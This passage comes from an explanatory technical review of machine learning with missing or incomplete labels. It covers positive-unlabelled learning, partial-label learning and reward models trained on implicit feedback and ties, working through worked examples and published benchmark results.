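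An error in the assumed prior carries over to the model's predictions. With cross-entropy and unlimited data, minimising the unbiased estimator gives each reply its true probability of being positive multiplied by the ratio of the assumed prior to the true prior, as long as the result stays below 1. If a developer assumed a prior of 0.2 when the true one was 0.3, a reply with a true probability of 0.7 would get 0.47, below the usual cut-off of 0.5, though the order of the replies wouldn't change.

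Positives and unlabelled cases alone don't always identify the prior π, even in unlimited quantities. Suppose 80% of known harmful replies contain an insult, compared with 24% of the pool. If harmless replies never contain insults, then 0.8π = 0.24 and the prior is 0.3. If 10% of harmless replies contain insults, a prior of 0.2 fits equally well, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The data only rule out priors above 0.3, because harmful replies alone would then account for more insults than the pool contains. To identify the prior, the developer needs an extra assumption, such as that some kind of reply occurs only among positives. The known harmful replies must also be a random sample of all harmful replies, or the 80% figure could be wrong.

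Checking a random sample of the pool is safer. If careful raters find 300 harmful replies in a sample of 1,000, the prior is 0.30, give or take about 0.03, and the estimate in the example lies between about 0.11 and 0.17. The raters also find 700 harmless replies, so the developer no longer has to learn from positives and unlabelled cases alone.

### When unlabelled cases beat labelled negatives

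Having no negatives can be less of a handicap than it seems. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared upper bounds on how far each kind of training falls short of the best classifier of the same type. With n₊ positives, n₋ negatives and nᵤ unlabelled cases, positive-unlabelled learning has the tighter bound when

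π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋

With a prior of 0.3 and 100 known positives, a pool of 10,000 unlabelled replies is a better choice than 100 labelled negatives, because the left side is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 and the right side is 0.07. Negatives make up 70% of the population, and 100 examples give a noisy estimate of the loss on them. The loss on the pool can be estimated much more precisely, and subtracting the positives' share adds only a little noise because positives have a weight of 0.3. The two options break even at 625 unlabelled replies.

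With an unlimited unlabelled pool, the 1/√nᵤ term disappears, and positive-unlabelled learning has a tighter bound than ordinary training if π/√n₊ is less than (1 − π)/√n₋. If it is greater, the same is true of learning from negatives and unlabelled examples. When the labelled examples are a random sample of the population, the numbers of positives and negatives follow the prior, so the condition for positive-unlabelled learning reduces to π < 0.5. For such a sample, a finite pool must be more than 20 times as large as the set of positives to give positive-unlabelled learning the tighter bound, even at the most favourable prior.

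In experiments with 45 positives and 5 negatives drawn from two overlapping clusters, the error rates crossed almost exactly where the theory predicted. Results on nine benchmark datasets, with 25 positives and 5 negatives, also matched the theory well. But five negatives are very few, and the theory compares upper bounds, which doesn't guarantee which classifier will do better. It also assumes a known prior and a model of limited flexibility. Kiryo and colleagues point out that the bounds become useless for a model that can fit anything.

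### One sample or two

The subtraction assumes the pool is a fair sample of the whole population. This holds in the two-sample setting, where the developer collects the positives and the pool separately. In the one-sample setting, the developer draws a single set of replies, users report some of the harmful ones, and the rest become the pool. Elkan and Noto's method is designed for the one-sample setting, and the unbiased and non-negative estimators for the two-sample setting.

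Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies are harmful and users report 75 of them. The remaining 925 replies include 225 harmful ones, or 24% instead of 30%. In general, the prior in the remaining pool is (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ). With the same losses per reply as before, the pool loss falls from 0.50 to 0.443, and the estimate of the negatives' share of the loss falls from 0.14 to 0.08. More reports make the estimate worse. If users report 225 harmful replies, the pool loss is 0.297 and the estimate is −0.06.

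Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many studies had run two-sample methods on one-sample data without adjusting for the mismatch. When they tested six two-sample methods on images, accuracy dropped as the number of labelled positives grew, as expected from the arithmetic. They correct this by putting the known positives back into the pool when computing the pool loss. In the example, this restores the pool to all 1,000 replies and its loss to the correct value of 0.50.

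They then compared 17 algorithms on four datasets, two of photographs, one of handwritten digits and one of letters. The data were fully labelled, and the researchers hid labels to create positive-unlabelled training sets. They divided each dataset's classes into positive and negative in two ways. They ran each algorithm with ten random hyperparameter settings (choices such as the learning rate) on each of three random splits of the data. The table gives test accuracy on the two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, where guessing would score about 50%. A and B mark the two divisions of the classes.

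| Method | CIFAR-10 A | CIFAR-10 B | ImageNette A | ImageNette B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator | 80.2 | 66.2 | 71.1 | 60.4 |
| Unbiased, repaired | 85.9 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Non-negative estimator | 82.0 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| Non-negative, repaired | 85.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 74.4 |
| Dist-PU | 81.6 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 64.0 |
| Dist-PU, repaired | 87.1 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| CVIR | 85.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.6 |

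The repair improved the unbiased estimator by up to 12 points, enough to reverse many published comparisons. But Dist-PU, which matches the share of predicted positives to the class prior, did worse with the repair on both B divisions. For the non-negative estimator, the repair raised accuracy on all four tasks but slightly lowered AUC, which measures ranking. This suggests that the repair mostly corrected a tendency to predict positive too often. On CIFAR-10 A, the share of the non-negative estimator's positive predictions that were correct rose from 77% to 84%.

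A different algorithm came first in each of the four test settings. Repaired Dist-PU led on CIFAR-10 A. CVIR, which trains on the unlabelled cases that look most reliably negative, led on ImageNette B and was within two points of the leader in the other three settings. Many gaps between good methods were under a point, which is too small to mean much with three data splits. The repaired unbiased estimator, which dates from 2015, came within two points of the best on CIFAR-10 but trailed by about four on ImageNette.

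### Choosing a model without negatives

Many of the algorithms had another hidden advantage in earlier studies. Researchers chose hyperparameters, or decided when to stop training, by checking accuracy on a validation set with labelled negatives. This isn't possible with only positive and unlabelled examples.

Wang and colleagues tested two substitutes. Proxy accuracy is

2π × (share of known positives called "yes") + (share of the pool called "no")

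and on average it equals true accuracy plus π. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of positives and clears 90% of negatives has an accuracy of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87 when the prior is 0.3. It says "no" to 69% of the pool, so its proxy accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.69 = 1.17. In the one-sample setting, the pool must again include the known positives. Proxy accuracy still needs the prior and randomly labelled positives.

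Proxy AUC is the chance that the model ranks a known positive above a random unlabelled case. It can be computed without the class prior, and on average it puts models in the same order as true AUC. But it doesn't depend on the classification cut-off, so selecting by it can produce a model that ranks cases well but classifies them badly. On CIFAR-10 A, the VPU algorithm reached 84.9% accuracy with settings selected by proxy accuracy, but only 65.7% with settings selected by proxy AUC.

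The non-negative estimator scored 82.0% with proxy accuracy, compared with 82.4% with the true labels. Holistic-PU did far worse, falling from 81.8% with the true labels to 50.2% with proxy accuracy. A published score that relied on labelled negatives could therefore be badly misleading for someone who has none. According to Wang and colleagues, a second benchmark, PU-Bench (2026), still assumes a validation set with true labels.

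### Rare positives

The benchmark's image tasks had equal numbers of positives and negatives, but fraud or dangerous replies may make up one case in a hundred. Zavitsanos and Paliouras address this imbalance by using focal loss in the non-negative estimator. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the target label. They set γ = 3, so an easy case at p = 0.9 keeps a thousandth of its loss, while a hard one at p = 0.3 keeps about a third. Training therefore concentrates on positives that look like negatives.

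They tested the method on 14 datasets in which 1% to 14% of cases were positive. They hid some of the positives, chosen either at random or with a preference for those close to negatives. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the datasets. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.06. Every method shown except SAREM builds on decision trees.

| Method | Random, 25% labelled | Random, 75% labelled | Biased, 25% labelled | Biased, 75% labelled |
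|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume-negative | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Unbiased estimator | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Non-negative estimator | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Non-negative with focal loss | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| SAREM | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| PU Hellinger forest | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Complete labels | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When only a quarter of the positives had labels, treating unlabelled examples as negative scored about a third as high as training on complete labels, and the better methods closed most of the gap. The focal version did best when labels were both scarce and biased. In the other settings, PU Hellinger forest, whose splitting criterion is less sensitive to class imbalance, did as well or better.

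The choice of model mattered even more than the choice of estimator. With a five-layer neural network in place of the trees, none of the four estimators tested scored above 0.14. The researchers did not tune the networks, which could probably do better. The experiments use one-sample data, while the formulas assume two samples, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. The bias that Wang and colleagues describe may therefore have worsened the results of all three estimators.

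Zavitsanos and Paliouras also tested the focal version with priors from a quarter of the true value to four times the true value. Performance remained good across the range, and the largest drops came from priors that were much too low. This is limited evidence that the method tolerates a wrong prior, because the precision-recall measure, like mean average precision, depends only on the ranking, which a wrong prior mostly doesn't change.

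Their last experiment uses data with real missing labels instead of simulated ones. The data are 47,086 annual financial reports from American companies, about 1% of which contained misstatements. Misstatements often take years to come to light, so for each test year from 2003 to 2014 the researchers trained on the previous three years and treated reports with undiscovered misstatements as unlabelled. This hid about 40% of the training positives. They then ranked the test year's reports, took as many from the top as there were misstatements that year, and measured what share were true misstatements. An existing neural network trained with assume-negative scored 17.6%, and the same design with the new estimator scored 19.1%. Decision trees with the new estimator reached 20.0%. These gains are much smaller than those on the simulated data. The test labels are also incomplete, since they include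 only misstatements that somebody eventually found.

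## How can a model learn from a set of possible labels?

A partial label narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and partial-label learning trains a classifier on these sets. *A Regularization Approach for Instance-based Superset Label Learning* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three people who look at a photograph of an elk and answer "cow", "deer" and "elk". Only one candidate can be correct, so evidence for "elk" is also evidence against "deer". Labels such as "dog" and "leash" don't exclude each other in this way, because both could be true of one photograph.

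Existing data often provides candidate sets without extra labelling. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, took them from screenplays, which list the characters in a scene but don't match them to faces. A coarse label also produces a candidate set. *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (2020) gives the example of labelling an arum lily "flower", which leaves every kind of flower as a candidate.

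People can also label an example by ruling out a class. A label such as "not a cow" is called a complementary label, and it leaves every other class as a candidate. If a worker answers "Is this a cow?" about random photographs from ten equally common classes, nine answers in ten will be "no", and each "no" is a complementary label. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2020) suggests that respondents to private survey questions could similarly rule out some wrong answers instead of giving the right one.

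### Three losses for one photograph

Suppose the only classes are deer, elk and cow, and annotators narrow the elk photograph down to "deer or elk". The model gives deer a probability of 0.6, elk 0.2 and cow 0.2. With one known label, the usual loss is −log of that label's probability, which is 0.51 for deer and 1.61 for elk. There are three common ways to handle the set:

- Averaging takes the mean of the candidates' losses, (0.51 + 1.61)/2 = 1.06.
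- The total-probability loss asks only that the answer be somewhere in the set, which gives −log(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.22.
- Re-weighting divides each candidate's probability by their total, giving weights of 0.75 for deer and 0.25 for elk and a loss of 0.75 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 1.61 = 0.79. After some training, it recomputes the weights from the model's new predictions and repeats. The best-known version is PRODEN, from *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2020).

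The gradients show what each loss does to the model. As before, a negative gradient raises a score.

| Treatment | Deer | Elk | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Total probability | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Re-weighting | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Correct label known to be elk | +0.60 | −0.80 | +0.20 |

Averaging pulls the candidates towards equal probabilities. Total probability and re-weighting have the same gradients here, and they would always match if re-weighting updated its weights before every step. But PRODEN uses weights from the previous pass through the data. These start out equal, so the first pass is plain averaging.

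### How a second photograph helps

The set "deer or elk" doesn't show which label is correct, so the model has to compare similar examples. Suppose a second, nearly identical photograph has the candidates "elk or cow". Elk is the only label in both sets. If the model makes the same prediction for both photographs, the total-probability loss is lowest when elk has a probability of 1. Averaging also ranks elk first, but its loss is lowest when elk has a probability of only 0.5 and deer and cow have 0.25 each.

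Averaging also rewards memorisation. That shared prediction has an average loss of 1.04. A flexible network could instead memorise each photograph's set and split its probability equally between the two candidates. This reduces the loss to 0.69, but the predictions no longer show that elk is the label shared by both sets. With total probability, predicting elk for both photographs already gives a loss of zero, so memorising the sets cannot reduce it further.

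However, re-weighting can reinforce an early mistake. In the example, deer gets three times as strong an upward push as elk, although elk is correct. Training on the first photograph alone can only widen deer's lead. Once the probability of cow is close to zero, the weights nearly equal the predictions and the gradient almost disappears, so only other photographs can correct the error. Giving deer all the weight would be worse, because elk's gradient would become +0.2 and training would lower the probability of the correct label.

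Starting with equal weights and changing them gradually reduces this risk. Wu and colleagues point out that older methods trained the model to convergence between updates, so it had time to fit the inaccurate early weights. Lv, Liu and colleagues argue in *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* (2021) that even gradual updates depend on what the model learns in the first phase, when training is close to averaging over the possible labels.

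They propose improving that phase with a bounded loss, which, unlike −log p, cannot grow without limit. A simple choice is 1 − p. Its average over deer and elk is 1 − (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, which depends only on the candidates' total probability, so it doesn't push the model to split that probability equally. But its gradient is tiny when p is close to zero, which can slow learning. Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between 1 − p and −log p. Lv and colleagues found that averaging it over the candidates often matched PRODEN in tests with simulated candidate sets.

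### What "provably consistent" means

Any guarantee needs an assumption about how the sets arise. Feng and colleagues assume that, given the true label, every set containing it is equally likely, except the set of all classes. With K classes there are 2^(K−1) − 1 such sets. If the classes were deer, elk and cow, an elk photograph would get "elk", "deer or elk" or "elk or cow" with a probability of one third each. A computer could produce such data by drawing random sets of labels, asking a person whether each set contains the right answer, and keeping those that get a "yes".

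They prove two kinds of consistency under this model. The total-probability loss is classifier-consistent, which means that with unlimited data, minimizing it gives the same classifier as training on the true labels. Re-weighting has a stronger property, risk consistency, which means that for any fixed classifier, the re-weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on average, apart from a constant factor.

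However, the proof for re-weighting uses the true probability of each class, while the algorithm uses the model's own estimates, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the locked-in mistake described above.

On CIFAR-10, with simulated label sets that followed the assumed model, re-weighting reached 78.5% accuracy and the total-probability method reached 75.7%. When the researchers generated less varied sets that fitted the model poorly, accuracy fell to 68.2% and 56.1% respectively. Re-weighting was still the best of the 13 methods they compared.

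### When the set is a clue

Uniformly random sets are a stronger assumption than re-weighting needs. By Bayes' rule, the correct weight for deer is proportional to

P(deer | photograph) × P(this set | photograph, deer)

and the weight for elk has the same form. If both animals would lead annotators to write "deer or elk" equally often, the second factor cancels and leaves 0.75 and 0.25.

Wu and colleagues call partial labels proper when this cancellation always works. In symbols, for a set S,

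P(S | x, y) = C(x, S) for every label y in S

The function C can depend on the photograph and the set, so blurry photographs can have larger sets, but C can't depend on which candidate is the true label. Wu and colleagues prove that the simple weights are correct exactly when this condition holds.

Real annotators could easily violate this assumption. Suppose that, for photographs like this one, they write "deer or elk" for 40% of elk but 10% of deer, because they usually recognise a deer. The correct weights are proportional to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for deer and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for elk, or 0.43 and 0.57 after rescaling. The simple weights would favour deer instead of elk. A developer would need to know the 40% and 10% figures to correct them, perhaps from a sample with trusted labels.

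Complementary labels are proper if the excluded class is a random choice among the wrong ones. In that case there is also an unbiased estimate of the ordinary loss:

(sum of the losses for all other classes) − (K − 2) × (loss for the excluded class)

For "not a cow" in the example, this is 0.51 + 1.61 − 1.61 = 0.51. The estimate has the same weakness as the unbiased estimator in positive-unlabelled learning. If the model lowers cow to 0.001 and raises elk to 0.399, the estimate falls to about −5.5, so a flexible model can reduce it almost without limit by pushing the excluded class's probability towards zero. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Feng and colleagues, an uncorrected estimator of this kind reached 17.7% accuracy with one network, compared with 68.1% for a non-negative version and 75.8% for the total-probability loss.

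### Labels that always appear together

More data does not help a model tell two labels apart if they always appear together. Suppose every photograph of a deer or an elk is given the set "deer or elk". A model may learn that there are two kinds of animal, but it cannot learn from these sets which kind is called "deer". The same problem occurs with a television series in which two characters share every scene.

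Cour and colleagues measure this danger by the ambiguity degree, γ. It is the highest probability, over all examples and all wrong labels, that a particular wrong label accompanies the true one. A wrong prediction therefore falls outside the candidate set at least 1 − γ of the time, which means

true error rate ≤ (share of predictions outside their sets) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and 1% of predictions fall outside their sets, the true error rate is at most 10%, but if γ is 1, the bound doesn't limit it at all.

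Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, prove that when γ is below 1, a method can learn by picking the classifier with the fewest predictions outside the candidate sets. The proof assumes that some classifier of the chosen type makes no errors, and that this type has limited flexibility. They also show that the method fails if a classifier can make mistakes while always predicting a label in the candidate set, because no amount of data would reveal the mistakes.

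A model can sometimes still learn when γ is 1. For example, if "elk" accompanies every "deer" label but no classifier of the chosen type would label those photographs "elk", the extra label does no harm. Liu and Dietterich acknowledge that this example is not very realistic.

With captions and screenplays, a developer can check for this problem by comparing the lists of names, without identifying any faces. When the candidates for a scene are exactly the people in it, Liu and Dietterich show that a model can learn to match names to faces if, for every pair of names, some scenes include one without the other. Most characters in the series *Lost* appear with different people in different scenes, and Cour and colleagues named eight of them with an error rate of 6% across 16 episodes. With 32 characters, the error rate was 13%.

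### Candidate sets from real annotators

Simulated sets of candidate labels can be quite different from real ones. *Exploiting the Potential Supervision Information of Clean Samples in Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Vong and Huang, 2025) reports that only about 1% of examples in its simulated datasets had a single candidate label, compared with around 30% in three real datasets (birdsong, footballers' faces and faces in the news) and 6% to 8% in two other real datasets.

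For a more realistic test, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Ten workers saw each photograph and could choose several of the ten classes. The researchers built two datasets from the answers:

| Dataset | How they made each set | Average size | True label missing |
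|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | All labels that any worker chose | 4.87 | 0.13% |
| Vaguest | The largest set from a single worker | 3.49 | 17.56% |

The workers chose only about 1.4 labels per photograph on average, so the large aggregate sets come mainly from disagreement between workers. Careless answers probably explain much of this disagreement, because CIFAR-10 includes classes as different as frogs and ships, and workers earned one cent for every ten photographs. The aggregate sets also lose useful information, because a label chosen by nine workers counts the same as a label chosen by one.

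As in positive-unlabelled learning, earlier studies had usually chosen hyperparameters with a correctly labelled validation set. In a pilot experiment, many algorithms gained more from adding those examples to the training data. The researchers' simplest substitute is the covering rate, the share of validation examples whose predicted label is in the candidate set. If every wrong label has the same chance c of being in a set, then

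covering rate = accuracy + c × (1 − accuracy)

If every wrong label has the same probability c of being a candidate, the covering rate ranks classifiers correctly even when c is unknown. With c = 0.5, for example, a covering rate of 0.9 means an accuracy of 0.8. If some wrong labels are more likely to be candidates than others, the covering rate may rank classifiers incorrectly.

The other substitute, approximated accuracy, gives partial credit when the predicted label is in the set. In the earlier example, a prediction of "deer" counts as 0.75 of a correct answer. The resulting score is right on average if the sets are proper and the model's probabilities are accurate, but an overconfident model can score too high.

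In practice, the covering rate worked better than approximated accuracy. On the vaguest sets, PRODEN reached 75.0% accuracy when the researchers chose settings by covering rate and 68.5% when they chose them by approximated accuracy. Using true labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training gave 76.9%.

The next table shows test accuracy for two standard image networks, ResNet and DenseNet, with selection by covering rate. "CC" is the total-probability method from Feng and colleagues.

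| Method | Aggregate, ResNet | Aggregate, DenseNet | Vaguest, ResNet | Vaguest, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 86.0 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| CC | 80.7 | 78.3 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Averaging, 1 − p type of loss | 55.1 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Averaging, generalised cross-entropy | 74.2 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| ABLE | 85.9 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| DIRK | 85.9 | 77.7 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| FREDIS | 85.0 | 81.3 | 74.6 | 71.4 |
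| ALIM | 63.5 | 56.6 | 65.5 | 61.9 |
| PiCO+ | 60.1 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 62.5 |

A different method came first in each column, but PRODEN was within 0.6 points of the top score in three of the four. It also did well on most of the benchmark's nine non-image datasets. PRODEN is a simple method from 2020, but it held up well against later ones, some of which need considerably more time and memory.

PRODEN also beat CC by up to five points, although the two would have identical gradients if PRODEN updated its weights before every step. PRODEN probably benefits from starting with equal weights and delaying their updates.

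ABLE and DIRK are designed for label sets that depend on the example. For instance, a blurry photo of a cat might get "dog" as a candidate label when a clear photo wouldn't. The best evidence for a more elaborate method is that DIRK led by about five points on the vaguest sets with ResNet. But with DenseNet, it scored about two points below PRODEN on the same sets, so its advantage may depend on the network.

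### Sets that leave out the true label

All the guarantees above assume that the true label is in the set. If annotators label an elk photograph "deer or cow", both total probability and re-weighting give elk a weight of zero and push its score down. This does the same damage as the false negatives that arise when unchecked categories are treated as absent.

Bounded losses limit the effect of any one set that omits the true label. Suppose the true label is elk but the set is "deer or cow", and the model gives elk a probability of 0.98 and deer and cow 0.01 each. The total-probability loss is 3.9 and would keep growing as the model became more certain of elk, while the average of 1 − p can never exceed 1. In simulations, Lv and colleagues found that averaging with generalised cross-entropy outperformed PRODEN when some sets omitted the true label.

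The human-annotated data only partly support this. Averaging with generalised cross-entropy matched or slightly beat PRODEN on the vaguest sets, but scored 8 to 12 points lower on the aggregate sets. FREDIS, ALIM and PiCO+ are designed for sets that may omit the true label, yet none beat PRODEN on the vaguest sets, and ALIM and PiCO+ trailed it by about 10 points or more.

With ResNet, PRODEN scored 11 points higher on the aggregate sets than on the vaguest ones, and with DenseNet it scored 8 points higher, even though the aggregate sets contain more wrong candidates. A developer who has several annotators' answers for each example should therefore be wary of shrinking the candidate sets if that excludes the true label more often.

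## How should a reward model read silence, ties and unrated responses?

Reward models learn from people's judgements, but people often don't give any. A user may read a good answer and leave without clicking anything, a rater may refuse to choose between two answers, and most answers never reach a rater. Mistakes in handling these cases affect both the reward model and the policy that developers then train to maximise its scores.

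### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a probability. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare tutoring replies:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

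If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 0.73 chance of being chosen. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and training raises A's score and lowers B's, with a gradient of size 0.27 on each. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the scores move the other way, with a gradient of size 0.73. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so comparisons can't show whether both responses are good or both are bad.

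Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the policy, without a separate reward model. A response's score is β × log(policy's probability of writing it / original model's probability of writing it), where β is a constant.

When people judge responses one at a time, the reward model is an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, and a missing rating creates the same problem as a category left unchecked in a photograph's labels.

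### Satisfied users who don't click

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models on copies, likes and shares, which are free to collect. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. A reward model that treats the lack of a response as disapproval would therefore learn to score conversational replies below factual answers.

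Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy happens only if the user is satisfied and also acts. This gives four groups, and three of them look the same in the logs:

| Group | Satisfied | Acts | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Silence |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Silence |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Silence |

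(A dissatisfied user is "active" if she would have copied a good answer.)

Two small networks on top of a frozen language model read each response. One estimates the probability s that the user is satisfied, and the other estimates the probability t that the user acts. ImplicitRM treats the two events as independent once the response is known, so the chance of a copy is st. If there was no copy, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

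s(1 − t) / (1 − st)

With s = 0.6 and t = 0.5, this is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The satisfaction network trains on the silent response as 0.43 of a "yes" and 0.57 of a "no". By the same reasoning, the action network trains on it as 0.29 of a "yes". A copy counts as a full "yes" for both networks. The method recomputes these fractions from the latest predictions at every step. When training ends, the satisfaction network becomes the reward model.

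Elkan and Noto split the labels of unlabelled cases in the same way, but they use one labelling rate for all positives. ImplicitRM has to learn a separate rate for each response from the same clicks it uses to learn satisfaction.

### One copy rate, several explanations

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased, so on average it equals the loss they would get from knowing every user's true opinion. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the four groups are correct. Copies alone don't determine them. Suppose users copy 30% of the responses of some kind:

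| Users satisfied | Satisfied users who act | Copy rate | Silent users who were satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 100% |

Every row fits the logs perfectly, including the top row, which is the assume-negative rule. More data of this kind wouldn't help, and neither would more training. If c is the true copy rate, the average gradient for the satisfaction network's raw score works out as

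(1 − s)(st − c) / (1 − st)

which is zero as soon as st equals c, whatever s is.

The loss doesn't even determine which network measures satisfaction. Swapping s and t in the formulas only swaps the two networks' losses, and both networks have the same design and read the same input. If both predictions start at 0.5 and follow these average updates, they stay equal and end at √0.3, or about 0.55. In practice, random starting weights will make them differ, but those weights are unrelated to satisfaction.

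Copy data alone can't separate a user's tendency to act from their satisfaction. One option is to give the two networks different inputs. If acting depended only on the type of task and satisfaction only on the quality of the answer, copy rates would reveal how satisfaction varies between answers, though not its overall level. A developer would have to assume that division holds, and ImplicitRM doesn't impose one. The frozen language model may help a little, since the default is itself a reward model whose features probably already reflect quality. But ImplicitRM also improved on assume-negative with general-purpose models from the Qwen3 and LLaMA2 families.

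As with other blanks, checking a random sample of silent users would be safer. If 43% of them said they were satisfied, the middle row would be about right.

### Simulated silence

The experiments use three datasets with explicit ratings: HelpSteer (helpfulness), UltraFeedback (an overall score from GPT-4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). The researchers split the ratings at the median into positive and negative, hid some of the positives, and tested each reward model on the true labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those labels that the model's predictions explain, so a perfect score is 1. The three middle rows are positive-unlabelled or noisy-label methods.

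| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume-negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative estimator | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| SelectMix | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| LaGAM | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM came first on all three, but the simulation doesn't test the problem that motivated the method. Satisfied users always acted, dissatisfied users acted half the time but left no trace either way, and the researchers then hid positives at random until a chosen share remained visible. By this description, every positive had the same chance of being visible, as ordinary positive-unlabelled learning assumes. Nothing in the data resembled the gap between factual answers and conversation, so ImplicitRM's lead over those methods is not evidence that it can handle such a gap.

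R² can also rise when the model gets no better at identifying who was satisfied. Suppose half of all responses satisfy the user, the model recognises these perfectly, and users copy half of the satisfying ones. Assume-negative then predicts 0.5 for the satisfying responses and 0 for the others, which gives an R² of 0.5. If both ImplicitRM networks settle at the square root of the copy rate, the prediction for satisfying responses rises to 0.71 and R² rises to 0.83, although the ranking of the responses hasn't changed.

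In one puzzling comparison, the researchers removed the "positive and passive" group and rescaled the others. By the formulas, every silent response then counts as a full "no", which makes the loss the same as the assume-negative loss. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF the two reduced versions of ImplicitRM (the other had a frozen action network) scored 0.65 and 0.68, while the assume-negative baseline scored 0.55. Some of the reported gain therefore probably comes from tuning or from when training stopped.

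Rescaling is less likely to explain the results of the last experiment, which used the reward models to train chatbots. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 77% for safety on the WildGuardMix benchmark after training with the assume-negative reward model, 84% with SelectMix and 88% with ImplicitRM. An AI judge decided which replies were safe, and training lasted only 20 steps.

### Findings that radiologists leave out

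When experts can recheck real data, they can measure how often something left unmentioned was present. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared written reports from the CheXpert collection with radiologists' later readings of the same images. The reports omitted an enlarged heart in 14 of the 32 cases where it was present, collapsed lung tissue in 21 of 55, and fluid around the lungs in 16 of 142. Among images whose reports didn't mention the finding, between 7% and 20% showed it.

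A model trained to write such reports also learns to leave findings out. The researchers edit a draft report into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that omits it. Ordinary DPO would favour the version without the finding whenever the original report didn't mention it. The researchers instead put the preference probability into the unbiased positive-unlabelled estimator, with a separate class prior for each finding, and report better detection of hidden findings.

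The estimator assumes that radiologists omit a given finding at random. But Kobayashi and colleagues explain that radiologists tend to leave out mild cases when something more urgent is on the image. They partly allow for this by treating each combination of finding, location and severity as a separate problem with its own labelling rate. Small left-sided fluid can then have a higher omission rate than a large pool, but the estimator still assumes that omissions within each group are random.

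### "Equally good" and "cannot tell"

A rater who declines to choose between two responses may think they are equally good, in which case the reward model should give them equal scores. Or she may be unable to tell which is better, in which case the true difference could be large. An interface with a single "tie" button records both cases the same way, and both differ from the case where nobody was asked to compare the responses.

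Training on a tie means setting the target to 0.5. For the responses with scores of 2 and 1, the gradient is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23, and the scores move towards each other. That is correct if the responses are equally good. But if they are two mathematical proofs and one contains an error that the rater can't find, training pulls the valid proof and the flawed one towards the same score. Masking is therefore safer when the rater answers "cannot tell", as it is for pairs that nobody compared.

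Masking genuine ties distorts the scores in another way. If 30% of raters prefer A, 10% prefer B and 60% call it a tie, dropping the ties leaves A with 75% of the votes, which implies a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives A 60% and a gap of about 0.4. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley-Terry formula to include ties. In a simulation with known rewards, the plain formula gave more biased estimates of preference strength than the extended one, but the simulated votes were generated with the extended formula, which gave that formula an advantage.

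The treatment of ties doesn't always matter. *RENEW* (2026), a method that uses preferences between predictions to learn how simple puzzle worlds behave, compared dropping ties with training on them with a label of 0.5. The differences were small and inconsistent across three puzzles.

### Ties that teach a model what to ignore

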